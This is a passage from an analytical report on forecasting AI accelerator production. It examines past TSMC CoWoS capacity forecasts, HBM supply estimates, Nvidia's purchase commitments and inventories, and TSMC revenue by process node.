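| March 2024 | TrendForce | | over 40 (+7%) | | |
| May 2024 | TrendForce | | 45–50 (+27%) | 50 (−29%) | |
| 2024 | TechPowerUp | | nearly 40 (+7%) | | |
| August 2024 | Chen and Shen | | | 60 (−14%) | 70–80 (−42%) |
| October 2024 | TrendForce | | | 80 (+14%) | 140–150 (+12%) |
| 2024 | Wccftech | | | 90 (+29%) | 130 (0%) |
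| December 2024 | TrendForce | | | 70 (0%) | 90 (−31%) |
| December 2024 | Nenni | | | 65–75 (0%) | 90–110 (−23%) |
| January 2025 | TrendForce | | | 75 (+7%) | |
| June 2025 | DIGITIMES | | | | 88 (−32%) |
| November 2025 | iTiger | | | | 120–130 (−4%) |
| January 2026 | Deep News | | | | 115 (−12%) |
| Later estimate | | 13–16 | 35–40 | 65–75 | 130 |

The May 2024 report overestimated capacity at the end of 2024 by 27%, then underestimated growth in 2025, predicting almost none in a year when capacity rose by nearly 90%. The size of the first error depends partly on the figure used for actual capacity at the end of 2024. It would be 19% if capacity was 40,000, and 36% if it was 35,000.

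The next table groups the same forecasts by how far ahead they looked.

| Forecast for the end of | Number | Average size of error | Average error | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same year | 7 | 14% | −1% | 3 | 4 |
| The next year | 12 | 21% | −14% | 8 | 2 |
| The year after that | 5 | 22% | −17% | 3 | 1 |

Forecasts for the year in which they were made were about as likely to be too high as too low, but forecasts for later years were usually too low. This is weak evidence of a permanent bias, because forecasters working at the same time tend to use the same information. Excluding the two DIGITIMES figures from the start of the AI boom shrinks the average error in forecasts for the following year from −14% to −7%. The six forecasts made in 2024 for the end of 2025 had an average error of zero, although individual errors reached 29%.

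#### The estimate for the end of 2026

Between August and December 2024, forecasts for the end of 2026 ranged from 70,000 to 150,000 wafers a month. MoneyDJ's sources first expected 100,000 to 120,000, then raised their forecast to between 140,000 and 150,000 because of urgent orders from AI customers. By June 2025, DIGITIMES expected only 88,000. It predicted weaker Nvidia orders and a sharp fall in exports to China, and thought a packaging shortage in 2026 was unlikely.

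Wei called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" in July 2026 (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*), and it was still in short supply in September (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). DIGITIMES had misjudged demand, and TSMC had time to add capacity. The equipment makers quoted in July said TSMC had originally planned capacity of 110,000 for the end of 2026, but they now expected more than 130,000.

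Forecasts for 2027 have risen even faster. In April 2026 Morgan Stanley expected 160,000 to 170,000 wafers a month, according to Wallstreetcn's *Morgan Stanley* (2026). By July the equipment makers considered 200,000 a low target, and market participants hoped for 240,000 to 260,000 by the end of the year. If the usual error for a next-year forecast applies, actual capacity could be anywhere from about 165,000 to 253,000 when the forecast is 200,000.

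### A year-end rate is not a year's output

Multiplying a factory's December capacity by 12 overstates how many wafers it could process that year if capacity was growing. If capacity rises steadily from 70,000 to 130,000 wafers a month over the year, it averages 100,000 a month, enough for 1.2 million wafers. Multiplying the final rate by 12 gives 1.56 million, which is 30% too high.

For any steady rise, the overestimate depends only on r, the final rate divided by the starting rate:

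final rate × 12 ÷ actual annual capacity = 2r ÷ (1 + r)

The overestimate is 33% if capacity doubles during the year and 11% if it grows by a quarter. The error is therefore largest during a ramp, when people most want the forecast.

*台積電（TSMC）的護城河從製程精度轉為封裝面積* (黃, 2026) puts TSMC's capacity at 120,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, or "about 1.44 million a year". That annual figure is correct for the year-end rate but overstates capacity for 2026 as a whole. If monthly capacity rose steadily from 70,000 to 120,000 wafers during the year, the total would be only 1.14 million.

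The DIGITIMES forecast from June 2025 avoids this mistake. It projects 1.313 million wafers for the whole industry in 2026, with 28% from other companies' CoWoS-like processes, which leaves about 945,000 for TSMC. DIGITIMES also expected TSMC's monthly capacity to grow by 26% during the year, from about 70,000 to 88,000. A steady rise between those two rates gives 947,000 wafers over the year. The forecast now looks 32% too low for the year-end rate, but only 21% too low for the year's total.

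The year's total also depends on when the expansion happened. If capacity stayed at 70,000 until July and then rose steadily to 130,000 by the end of the year, the total would be 1.02 million wafers. If all the growth came in the first half, the total would be 1.38 million. A late rise may be closer to what happened in 2026, since JPMorgan expected TSMC to add capacity in the second half.

### From packaging wafers to accelerators

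Fewer accelerators fit on each CoWoS wafer as packages get larger. Engineers measure package size in reticles. One reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print in a single exposure, about 830 square millimetres according to TSMC's *2024 Annual Report*. In 2024, TSMC began producing 3.5-reticle packages with CoWoS-L, its newer version of CoWoS. Packages of 5.5 reticles, with room for 12 HBM stacks, entered volume production in 2026, and TSMC plans a 14-reticle version with 24 stacks by 2029.

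The table shows how many square packages fit in a regular grid on a 300 mm wafer with an unusable 3 mm edge. The last column assumes 130,000 wafers a month and the 98% packaging yield that TSMC reported in May 2026.

| Package size | Packages per wafer | Working packages a month |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 reticles | 16 | 2.04 million |
| 5.5 reticles | 9 | 1.15 million |
| 14 reticles | 2 | 0.25 million |

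Increasing package size from 3.5 to 5.5 reticles cuts the number of packages per wafer by 44%. Large square packages also leave much of a round wafer unused. 黃 estimates that only about 45% of the area is usable, which would mean seven 5.5-reticle packages per wafer instead of nine.

Yield now has much less effect on output, since an improvement from 95% to 98% adds only about 3%. A new design can still start with a low yield, as CoWoS-L did with Nvidia's Blackwell until a mask change fixed the problem in late 2024, according to Epoch AI.

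TSMC's next packaging process, CoPoS, replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel. 黃 reports that the first panels will be 310 mm square, large enough for 16 packages of 5.5 reticles each. TrendForce reported plans for pilot production in mid-2027 and full mass production in 2028 or 2029. Once CoPoS is in mass production, figures in wafers per month will leave out part of TSMC's packaging capacity.

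#### Capacity outside TSMC

Amkor and ASE, two large packaging companies, also assemble accelerators. In June 2026 TrendForce reported an estimate that outside packagers would add capacity for 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month, bringing the industry's total close to 200,000. Outside packagers would then have around 30% of capacity.

Their share of accelerators is probably much smaller. DIGITIMES's *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026) forecasts shipments of 26 million high-end cloud accelerators in 2027, with TSMC packaging 85.8% of them. That leaves 14.2%, or about 3.7 million, for other companies.

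Double counting may explain part of the difference. If TSMC joins the chips to the interposer wafer and ASE mounts the finished pieces on substrates, adding their capacities together counts the same wafer twice. Outside packagers may also use some of their capacity for other products.

The DIGITIMES forecast is consistent with the capacity reports. TSMC's share of the forecast is 22.3 million accelerators. If its capacity rises steadily from 130,000 to 200,000 wafers a month during 2027, it can process 1.98 million wafers that year, which works out to about 11 accelerators per wafer. That is between the 9 and 16 packages per wafer in the table, as expected for a mix of package sizes.

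CoWoS figures exclude Intel's EMIB, which connects dies through small silicon bridges inside the substrate instead of a full interposer. A customer that moves from CoWoS to EMIB raises the total supply of accelerators without changing TSMC's capacity. 黃 estimates that testing another supplier's packaging and moving production there takes at least two to three years, so most switches announced in 2026 would have little effect before 2028.

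### High-bandwidth memory

HBM suppliers mostly disclose revenue, not the number of stacks they can make. Epoch AI estimates the size of the market by dividing one supplier's HBM revenue by its market share. Micron's HBM revenue, for example, was nearly $2 billion in the quarter that ended in August 2025. A 21% share implies a market of $9.5 billion, but an 18% share implies $11.1 billion and a 24% share implies $8.3 billion.

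One supplier's growth can be a poor guide to the whole market. Micron's quarterly HBM revenue roughly doubled between early 2025 and the summer, while Epoch estimates that the market grew only 46%, from $6.5 billion to $9.5 billion. If both figures are right, Micron's share grew from about 15% to 21%, so some of its extra sales replaced a competitor's instead of adding to the total supply of memory.

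Converting revenue into a number of accelerators also requires a memory price. Epoch estimates that the market reached $11.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025. At a hypothetical $15 per gigabyte, that would buy 747 million gigabytes, enough for 2.6 million of Nvidia's B300 accelerators, which have 288 gigabytes each. At $20, it would buy enough for only 1.9 million. Either amount of memory would supply 3.6 times as many of the older H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each.

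#### Market forecasts

Early forecasts of HBM demand, like those for packaging, were too low. In June 2023 TrendForce expected the main AI accelerators to carry 290 million gigabytes of HBM that year, with growth of at least 30% in 2024, which implies at least 377 million gigabytes. Epoch estimates that the four largest American designers used $12.1 billion of HBM in 2024. Even at $20 per gigabyte, that is 605 million gigabytes, 60% more than the minimum TrendForce's forecast implied.

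Later estimates of market size agree more closely. Micron put the market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, and Goldman Sachs estimated $36 billion for 2025. This agreement gives some confidence in the annual totals, but it doesn't test forecasts made several years ahead. Epoch used the annual figures to check its quarterly estimates, so the match between the two sets is not independent evidence.

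Quarterly changes can be misleading. Epoch's market estimate fell 13% in the first quarter of 2025, then rose 22% in the second. Chinese buyers had inflated the previous quarter's figure by stockpiling memory in December 2024, before American export controls took effect, so the drop was not a sign of weaker accelerator production.

#### What "sold out" means

When a memory maker says it is sold out, customers have claimed its planned output for a period. This is good evidence that new capacity will not sit idle, but it doesn't show how large the output is, and supply can still grow. In May 2024, TSMC's advanced packaging was reportedly fully booked through 2025, and its CoWoS capacity was expected to reach 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. TSMC then built about 20,000 wafers a month more than expected.

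"Sold out" can also describe different degrees of shortage. SK hynix and Micron had sold all their HBM for 2025, and TSMC's chief executive repeatedly described CoWoS as sold out. Epoch estimates that the four American designers used 97% of the world's HBM in the last quarter of 2025 but only 84% of CoWoS capacity. Other customers may have used the rest of the CoWoS capacity, or some older lines may have had room while the newer CoWoS-L lines were full. In either case, memory looks like the tighter limit.

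#### Customer qualification

Memory has to pass each customer's qualification tests before it can go into that customer's accelerators, so a plant can make HBM in volume without easing Nvidia's shortage. A supplier that passes can sell existing output to a new customer, which means qualification affects supply even when no new factory opens.

This makes a qualification delay different from a construction delay. If a supplier has HBM capacity for 100,000 wafers a month but only 60% of its output meets a customer's requirements, approving the rest raises that customer's potential supply by two-thirds without increasing the number of HBM wafers in the world. Epoch cites changes in the qualification schedule for HBM3E, the generation used in Blackwell, as one reason the market grew unevenly in 2024 and 2025.

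#### The position in late 2026

Memory was probably still limiting accelerator output in late 2026, although the evidence is less direct than for 2025. In April, Morgan Stanley named HBM and ABF substrates, the boards that carry the finished package, as the main constraints on AI chips. It did not consider electricity a bottleneck for chip demand. SEMI's higher December forecast for DRAM equipment also suggests that memory makers wanted more capacity.

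The packaging shortage, by contrast, may be easing. In June, institutional investors expected the gap between CoWoS supply and demand to shrink from about 20% to 10% by the end of 2026, and TrendForce expected the worst of the shortage to ease by 2027. If they are right, further increases in CoWoS capacity will be a weaker indicator of accelerator output, and HBM supply will matter more.

HBM revenue will be hard to interpret in that case because memory prices rose steeply in 2026. High prices for ordinary DRAM also make HBM a less obvious choice for plants that can produce either. A forecaster would need to know how much of each plant's output will be HBM that customers have approved, and suppliers rarely publish that.

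## Purchase commitments and inventories

Memory makers and packaging companies rarely publish their output, but Nvidia, their largest customer, reports every quarter how much it has ordered and what it has in stock. Its accounts therefore provide information about the same supply chain from the buyer's side.

A purchase commitment is a contract to buy parts or manufacturing capacity in the future. A prepayment is money the buyer pays before delivery, often to reserve capacity or help a supplier expand. Inventory is what the company already holds, and accountants divide it into raw materials, work in process and finished goods.

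| Figure | What it covers | Time before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase commitments | Wafers, memory, packaging and other parts on order | 10 weeks to 2 years or more |
| Prepayments | Part of the same orders, already paid for | Similar, or longer if the money helps to build a plant |
| Raw materials | Mainly HBM, with substrates and power components | 8 weeks or more |
| Work in process | Processor dies and unfinished packages | Up to 10 weeks |
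| Finished goods | Completed accelerators | Days to several quarters, or never |

Nvidia publishes these figures three to five weeks after each quarter ends. By then, up to half of the work in process may already be finished.

Purchase commitments give the longest notice of a production ramp. Nvidia has to order memory and other components more than a year ahead, often under prepaid contracts that it can't cancel, according to a company filing described by Fortune (2025). Such a contract is strong evidence that a supplier will make the parts, but not that anyone will buy the accelerators.

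Some commitments are unrelated to chip supply. *Nvidia 10-Q for period ended October 26, 2025*, a set of notes on another filing, lists $50.3 billion for manufacturing, supply and capacity, and a separate $26 billion for cloud services. Prepaid supply agreements came to $3.5 billion. A year later, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reported $390 billion in commitments to suppliers and $540 billion in commitments to suppliers and customers together. Using the larger figure to measure parts on order would overstate them by 38%.

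Announcements of individual agreements can show which parts Nvidia expects to run short of. In November 2026, Nvidia said new agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics would support more substrate production at existing factories.

### Nvidia's orders and its later sales

The table compares Nvidia's commitments and inventory with its data-centre revenue over the following year. Figures up to January 2025 come from Nvidia's annual and quarterly accounts, and Epoch AI compiled the yearly revenue. Later figures come from Boardroom Alpha, Fortune (2026), Nvidia (2026) and secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automated summary of the November filing.

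Three of the figures need some arithmetic:

- Commitments for July 2025 are worked back from a 63% rise in the next quarter, given in a summary of Nvidia's earnings call reposted by climateerinvest (2025).
- Commitments for April 2026 are the $145 billion total in Financial News' *Nvidia's Supply Chain Investment Just Crossed $145 Billion* (2026) minus inventory, which that total includes.
- Data-centre revenue for the quarter to January 2026 is the total of $68.1 billion reported by Nvidia minus about $6 billion for its other businesses.

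All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| End of | Supply commitments | Inventory | Data-centre revenue, next quarter | Data-centre revenue, next four quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | 9.0 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 15.0 |
| January 2023 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 4.3 | 47.5 |
| January 2024 | 16.1 | 5.3 | 22.6 | 115.3 |
| January 2025 | 30.8 | 10.1 | 39.1 | 193 |
| July 2025 | 31 | 15.0 | 51.2 | 277 |
| October 2025 | 50.3 | 19.8 | 62 | 334 |
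| January 2026 | 95.2 | 21.4 | 75 | 394 (partly guidance) |
| April 2026 | 119 | 26 | 89.0 | |
| July 2026 | 279 | 31.6 | 107.6 | |
| October 2026 | 390 | | 122 (guidance) | |

Changes in purchase commitments correctly predicted the direction of data-centre revenue in three of the four years that the January figures can test. The prediction was wrong in the most important case, when commitments fell by nearly half in the year to January 2023 and data-centre revenue then more than tripled.

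Commitments were much worse at predicting the size of the change in revenue. A simple forecast multiplies current commitments by the previous year's ratio of revenue to commitments. Commitments of $16.1 billion in January 2024 were followed by $115.3 billion of revenue, a ratio of 7.2. Multiplying the $30.8 billion of commitments in January 2025 by that ratio gives a forecast of $221 billion, which was 14% too high. The same method gave only $8 billion for the year to January 2024, when revenue was $47.5 billion, and it gives almost $600 billion for the current year.

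Over the four years, this method was off by an average of $78 billion. Assuming no change in revenue would have been off by $95 billion, and repeating the previous year's growth rate by $55 billion. The commitments therefore predicted revenue better than the first baseline (a skill score of 0.18) but worse than the second (−0.42).

Quarterly changes were even less informative. Between October 2025 and July 2026, quarterly growth in commitments ranged from 25% to 134%, but data-centre revenue grew by 18% to 21% in each of the quarters that followed.

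One reason is that Nvidia is ordering further ahead. When commitments nearly doubled in the quarter to January 2026, the company said it had secured supply for demand "beyond the next several quarters", Fortune reported. Dividing commitments by quarterly cost of goods sold gives a rough measure of how many quarters they will last. That figure rose from about three in October 2025 to 13 in October 2026. The orders will run out sooner than that because production is growing. If costs rise 70% next year, the $390 billion of commitments would cover about two years at the new rate.

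Purchase commitments also rise with prices, so orders placed at higher memory prices increase the total without adding chips. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% in the current quarter, which would raise its cost per dollar of sales by about 13%.

Nvidia's revenue forecast is a better guide to the scale of growth than the rise in its purchase commitments. Those commitments roughly tripled between January and July. In August 2026, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that supply would allow revenue to grow by about 70% the following year and that demand was much greater (Fortune, 2026). Nvidia raised its forecast in November.

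### From an inventory balance to a number of chips

Inventory covers a much shorter period than commitments, so it is easier to convert into accelerators. On 25 January 2026, Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory: $3.8 billion of raw materials, $8.8 billion of work in process and $8.8 billion of finished goods. Accountants value inventory at what it cost to produce. Epoch AI therefore divides each balance by the production cost of a chip, after removing the part that belongs to Nvidia's other products:

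accelerators = inventory balance × accelerator share ÷ production cost per accelerator

Epoch puts the accelerator share at 70% to 80%, in line with Nvidia's revenue. It estimates that the B200, the first main Blackwell accelerator, costs about $6,400 to make. The newer B300 has 96 gigabytes more memory, which at $15 a gigabyte would bring its cost to about $7,800.

The next table works through the balances with an accelerator share of 75% and Epoch's middle estimates for the mix of chips.

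| Inventory | Amount counted | Cost per accelerator | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | $1.4 billion of HBM | $4,320 for memory only | Memory for 330,000 |
| Work in process | $6.6 billion | $7,500 | 880,000 Blackwells |
| Finished goods, H200 | $2.45 billion | $3,480 | 700,000 |
| Finished goods, other | $4.8 billion | $7,500 | 640,000 Blackwells |

The raw materials row is the least certain. Epoch assumes that HBM makes up 30% to 70% of the accelerator-related balance, which would be enough memory for 200,000 to 460,000 B300s.

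Work in process poses a different problem because an unfinished accelerator is recorded at less than its full cost. Epoch estimates that about 70% of these units have started packaging and contain both dies and memory, while the rest are only processor dies. If those dies cost $1,000 per accelerator, the same $6.6 billion would represent 1.2 million units instead of 880,000.

The two Blackwell rows total about 1.5 million accelerators. Epoch assumes that Nvidia sells such inventory within roughly a quarter, and the next quarter's sales support this. Nvidia's data-centre revenue that quarter was about $75 billion. If 82% of that came from computing products at $40,000 per accelerator, Nvidia sold about 1.5 million. The close match is partly luck, since a price of $45,000 would give 1.4 million.

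Dividing the $4.8 billion of finished Blackwells by their $40,000 selling price instead of their production cost would have wrongly given 120,000 accelerators, less than a fifth of the estimate in the table.

#### What the mix of inventory shows

Growing inventory can reflect either stockpiled parts or unsold chips, so it helps to know how much of it is finished. *Nvidia's inventory build shifts upstream as memory costs bite* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that raw materials and work in process made up 78% of Nvidia's inventory in July 2026, up from 42% a year earlier. Nvidia was stocking up on parts rather than struggling to sell chips: raw materials and work in process rose from $6.3 billion to $24.6 billion, while finished goods fell from $8.7 billion to $7 billion.

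Hsiao linked the increase to scarce memory for Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in the next quarter, so the increase did signal a ramp, but it was less useful for estimating the ramp's size. The value of parts and unfinished chips had almost quadrupled in a year, partly because memory cost more, while data-centre revenue in the following quarter was 2.1 times its level a year earlier.

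AMD shows the opposite pattern. Its finished-goods inventory doubled during 2025 to about $2.2 billion, then rose to $2.5 billion by March 2026, even though its AI accelerator revenue fell between the end of 2025 and March. The increase could reflect unsold accelerators, as Epoch suspects. But AMD also makes processors for ordinary servers and doesn't report their inventories separately, so Epoch estimates that accelerators make up anywhere from 15% to 70% of the total.

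The method doesn't work for Google and Amazon. Outside partners handle the manufacturing of their accelerators, so unfinished chips don't appear on either company's balance sheet.

### Double ordering

In a shortage, customers have a reason to order more than they need. Suppose three companies each need 100,000 accelerators, but the supplier can make only 200,000 and divides them in proportion to orders. If one company orders 200,000 and the others order 100,000 each, the first gets everything it needs and the others get half of what they need. If all three order 200,000, each gets about 67,000. Orders then total 600,000 accelerators, twice what the companies need.

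When the supplier expands output to 300,000 accelerators, each company receives the 100,000 it wanted and cancels the rest. These cancellations remove half the order book, although no company's needs have changed. A forecaster who treated the original orders as real demand would have expected a shortage of 300,000 even after the expansion.

Prepaid contracts that buyers can't cancel discourage false orders by making them expensive. They also determine who pays for a mistake. If Nvidia's customers order too much and then cancel, Nvidia still owes its suppliers for the parts.

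At the start of 2022, during a worldwide chip shortage, Nvidia had $9 billion of supply commitments, and graphics cards for games were still its largest business. Demand for the cards then collapsed. Nvidia took charges of $1.34 billion in the quarter to July, mostly for inventory it no longer expected to sell, and another $702 million in the following quarter, largely because of weaker data-centre demand in China. Its total revenue for the year was flat at about $27 billion.

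It is unclear how much of the lost demand had come from double ordering. A fall in gaming and cryptocurrency mining would have left Nvidia with the same surplus even if every earlier order had been genuine. Either way, large purchase commitments were followed by unsold chips instead of higher sales.

The correction then produced a second false signal. By January 2023, just before the boom in AI accelerators, Nvidia's inventory had doubled and its purchase commitments had fallen by nearly half, which looked like the start of a long slump. Nvidia had not yet placed most of its orders for the boom.

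Outsiders can look for signs of the next correction in Nvidia's provisions, the amounts it sets aside for inventory it may not sell. These were $378 million in the quarter to October 2025, up only slightly from $322 million a year earlier (Game Industry Library, 2025). At the end of that quarter, Nvidia had also set aside $2.77 billion for parts it had agreed to buy but might not need. But provisions usually come late, because a company records them only after lowering its own forecast.

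### Accelerators made but not sold

Demand can also disappear because of a government decision. When the United States restricted exports of the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase obligations. Epoch attributes $1.9 billion of this to inventory, which at the H20's production cost is equivalent to 600,000 to 700,000 unsold accelerators. At sales of about 350,000 a quarter, that was almost half a year's supply.

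Most of the remaining $2.6 billion was probably for parts that Nvidia had ordered but not yet turned into accelerators. Counting the whole charge as finished H20s would therefore more than double the estimated number of stranded chips.

Epoch assumes that Nvidia completed about three-quarters of these H20s between February and April 2025. Suppliers had made many of the dies and memory stacks in late 2024. A forecast based on wafers and packaging would have correctly predicted how many chips were made, but not how many were sold.

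The roughly 700,000 H200s that Reuters reported in stock at the end of 2025 are a more ambiguous case. Nvidia probably intended to sell them to Chinese customers once it had permission. They made up 28% of the value of Nvidia's finished goods in January 2026, but more than half of the finished accelerators, because an H200 costs less than half as much to make as a Blackwell. Someone who assumed the whole balance was Blackwells about to ship would have overestimated the number of finished Blackwells by almost 40%.

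Permission to export doesn't guarantee sales. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in November 2025 that large Chinese orders "never materialized" and blamed geopolitics and local competition. A year later, Nvidia was still assuming no data-centre computing revenue from China in its next quarter.

Accelerators that have been written down can still be sold later. AMD wrote down $800 million of its MI308X accelerators in 2025 and reversed $360 million of that later in the year, when it received export licences and sold some of them. A forecaster should count such chips only in the quarter they were made, because counting them again when they are sold would show a rise in supply without any new production.

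### Capex plans, share prices and order books

Cloud companies' capex plans show how much Nvidia's customers intend to spend, usually for the year ahead, but the money also pays for buildings and power equipment. Amazon's plan for 2026 is $200 billion. Epoch based its estimate of about 390,000 Trainium accelerators for the first quarter on past growth and used Amazon's plan only to check it.

These plans also leave out a growing part of the market. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia earned $60.1 billion of data-centre revenue from the largest cloud companies and $47.5 billion, or 44% of the total, from smaller AI cloud providers and other businesses. Revenue from this second group almost tripled in a year, while revenue from the large cloud companies grew by about 70%.

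Investors were far less confident than these orders suggest. The PHLX index of chip shares fell by a quarter over October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St. Reuters reported that investors worried about how companies would finance AI projects, whether the spending would pay off and whether politics would slow data centre construction.

Nvidia's accounts give some support to these worries. The amount customers owed it rose 64% between January and July 2026, while quarterly revenue rose 41%, so customers were taking longer to pay or were buying later in the quarter. In August, Nvidia announced partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock and other investment firms to raise more than $500 billion of outside capital for AI infrastructure. It also has a financial stake in some of its own demand through its commitments to customers, which totaled about $150 billion by November. When Nvidia's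 supply commitments were less than a third of their present level, Financial News had already compared its supply spending to 1999, just before the dot-com crash.

On this reading, the growth in Nvidia's orders for parts is more a risk than a forecast of demand. If smaller customers lose their funding, Nvidia will have two years of parts on order and too few buyers, as it did on a much smaller scale in 2022.

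The optimistic reading is that Nvidia can see customer orders that investors can't. Its record over the past year supports this. GamesBeat's *Nvidia has visibility into $500B in AI chip revenue through 2026* reported that in November 2025 the company had "visibility" of $500 billion in revenue from Blackwell and Rubin from the start of 2025 to the end of 2026. Data-centre revenue from February 2025 to October 2026 was about $465 billion. Adding about $80 billion for the rest of 2026 and subtracting $20 billion for older chips gives $525 billion, only 5% above the original figure.

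Share prices were a worse indicator over the same period. Bank of Scotland's *Nvidia ‘delivered the goods and then some’ in bullish Q3 earnings* describes a sell-off in technology shares before those November 2025 results, caused by fears that AI companies were overvalued. Fortune (2025) reported similar fears of a bubble. Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew 110% in the following year, so the sell-off was a false alarm about chip output.

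Share prices can still be useful despite one false alarm, and Chow and Choy found that the NASDAQ index helped to predict the boom and bust around 2000. But the latest fall is probably a poor guide to output in 2027. Nvidia has already ordered many of the parts, often under contracts it can't cancel, and its inventory of finished goods fell by about a fifth between January and July 2026 while sales grew. If demand weakens next year, the first effects are more likely to be lower prices and unsold accelerators than lower production. Production would fall later, once Nvidia stopped replacing filled orders.

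## Foundry revenue and its split by process and market

TSMC's sales show which wafers are finished, about 10 weeks before the accelerators made from them are sold, while Nvidia's accounts show what it has ordered. TSMC publishes its sales every month, but they also include chips for phones, PCs and cars, so it is hard to tell how much of any change comes from AI.

### What TSMC publishes

Taiwan requires listed companies to report each month's sales by the 10th of the next month. TSMC's monthly report gives total sales, with no split by product. The company publishes more detail about two weeks after each quarter ends.

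| Figure | What it covers | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly sales | All revenue, in New Taiwan dollars | By the 10th of the next month |
| Revenue by process | Each node's share of wafer revenue | About two weeks after the quarter ends |
| Revenue by market | Shares of total revenue from high-performance computing (HPC), phones, cars and other markets | Same day |
| Guidance | Expected revenue for the quarter under way, in US dollars | Same day |

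A single month's change in sales means little, because a large delivery that slips from the last day of one month to the first day of the next distorts both months. TSMC's sales rose 10.1% in August 2026 and fell 0.6% in September (권, *TSMC, 3분기 매출 62.7조원 '사상 최대'…시장 전망치 웃돌아*, 2026), then rose 14.7% in October to a record NT$586.9 billion (黃, *台積電10月營收衝上5,868億元！再創單月歷史新高、年增近6成*, 2026). Comparing three months of sales with the same three months a year earlier, a method described in Custer Consulting Group's *Walt Was Right* (2026), smooths out most of this distortion and also allows for the yearly cycle of phone launches.

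Exchange rates cause a larger distortion. TSMC's customers mostly pay in US dollars, but the company reports monthly revenue in New Taiwan dollars. In the third quarter of 2025, revenue grew 40.8% in US dollars and only 30.3% in local currency, according to TSMC (2025). A year later, it grew 41.2% in US dollars and 50.9% in local currency, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Projects 58% Fourth-Quarter Revenue Growth as Expansion Weighs on Margins* (2026). Anyone following only the monthly figures would have seen growth speed up sharply, although it barely changed in US dollars.

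Whether TSMC's October 2026 sales of NT$586.89 billion were on pace to exceed its forecast for the quarter depends on the exchange rate used. TSMC expected revenue of $52.3 billion to $54.3 billion, assuming 31.8 New Taiwan dollars to the US dollar. At that rate, three months of sales at October's level would total $55.4 billion, more than the top of the range. EconoTimes' *TSMC's October Sales Hit Record NT$586.89 Billion, Up 59.7% From 2025* (2026) converted the month's sales to $17.8 billion, which implies a rate of about 33. Three months at that level would total $53.4 billion, almost exactly the middle of the range.

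### From revenue to wafers

TSMC also reports the total number of wafers it ships each quarter, but most of them use older processes. For a single advanced process, outsiders have to estimate the number:

wafers = node revenue ÷ price per wafer

Wafer revenue excludes packaging, testing and mask-making. Epoch AI's figures imply that wafer revenue was about 85% of TSMC's total revenue in the last quarter of 2025. The 3 nm process brought in 28% of wafer revenue that quarter, or $8.01 billion. Taking 28% of total revenue instead would give $9.4 billion, which is 18% too high.

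$8.01 billion corresponds to about 400,000 wafers at Epoch's middle price of $20,000 a wafer, 364,000 at $22,000, and 471,000 at $17,000. The table compares Epoch's middle estimates for 2025 with SemiAnalysis' wafer counts, which Epoch uses as a check. The last column gives the wafer price at which the two would match.

| Quarter of 2025 | 3 nm revenue | Wafers at $20,000 | SemiAnalysis' estimate | Matching price |
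|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.87 billion | 244,000 | 215,000 | $22,700 |
| Second | $6.03 billion | 302,000 | 285,000 | $21,200 |
| Third | $6.64 billion | 332,000 | 300,000 | $22,100 |
| Fourth | $8.01 billion | 400,000 | 385,000 | $20,800 |

The two estimates of output are only 4% apart in the last quarter, but they differ more on growth. Output rose 64% between the first and last quarters if the price is assumed to be fixed, and 79% according to SemiAnalysis. If SemiAnalysis is right, the average price fell by about 8% and revenue grew less than output. Epoch notes that the average price can change as customers move between versions of the 3 nm process or negotiate different terms.

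A price rise has the opposite effect. Suppose TSMC ships 400,000 wafers in each of two quarters but raises the price from $20,000 to $22,000. Revenue rises from $8 billion to $8.8 billion, and a forecaster who still divides by $20,000 will overestimate shipments by 40,000 wafers. At the 18 working accelerators per wafer used in earlier examples, that is enough for 720,000 accelerators.

TSMC's gross margin gives a rough idea of how large this error could be. It rose from 59.5% in the third quarter of 2025 to 66.4% a year later, so the cost of producing $100 of sales fell from $40.50 to $33.60. If the average cost of a wafer had stayed the same, prices would have risen by about 21%, and volume would have grown by only 17% while revenue grew by 41%.

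The actual price rise was probably smaller. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, attributed the second quarter's margin gain mainly to lower costs and higher factory utilization, according to LSEG's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). In July, S&P Global (2026) reported that analysts also expected more growth from wafer volume and utilization than from pricing. Foundry revenue is therefore a better measure of output than memory revenue, which grew in 2026 mostly because prices rose.

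### How new processes have ramped

The revenue split by process shows when a new technology starts producing chips in quantity. The table follows TSMC's last two completed ramps through its quarterly reports, each from the first quarter in which the process had its own share of wafer revenue.

| Quarter of the ramp | 5 nm, from the third quarter of 2020 | 3 nm, from the third quarter of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
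| First | 8% | 6% |
| Second | 20% | 15% |
| Third | 14% | 9% |
| Fourth | 18% | 15% |
| Fifth | 18% | 20% |
| Sixth | 23% | 26% |

The 5 nm process took two quarters to reach 20% of wafer revenue, while 3 nm took five. The 3 nm ramp also started late, since the process first appeared in the revenue split two quarters after Wei's original target for its first revenue, though earlier sales may have been too small to report.

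Both processes' share of revenue fell by about six percentage points in their third quarter of sales. Each drop came in January to March, when Apple needs fewer chips after its autumn phone launch, but a forecaster could have mistaken it for a production problem. A smaller seasonal drop followed in early 2025, when 3 nm revenue fell 19% from the previous quarter.

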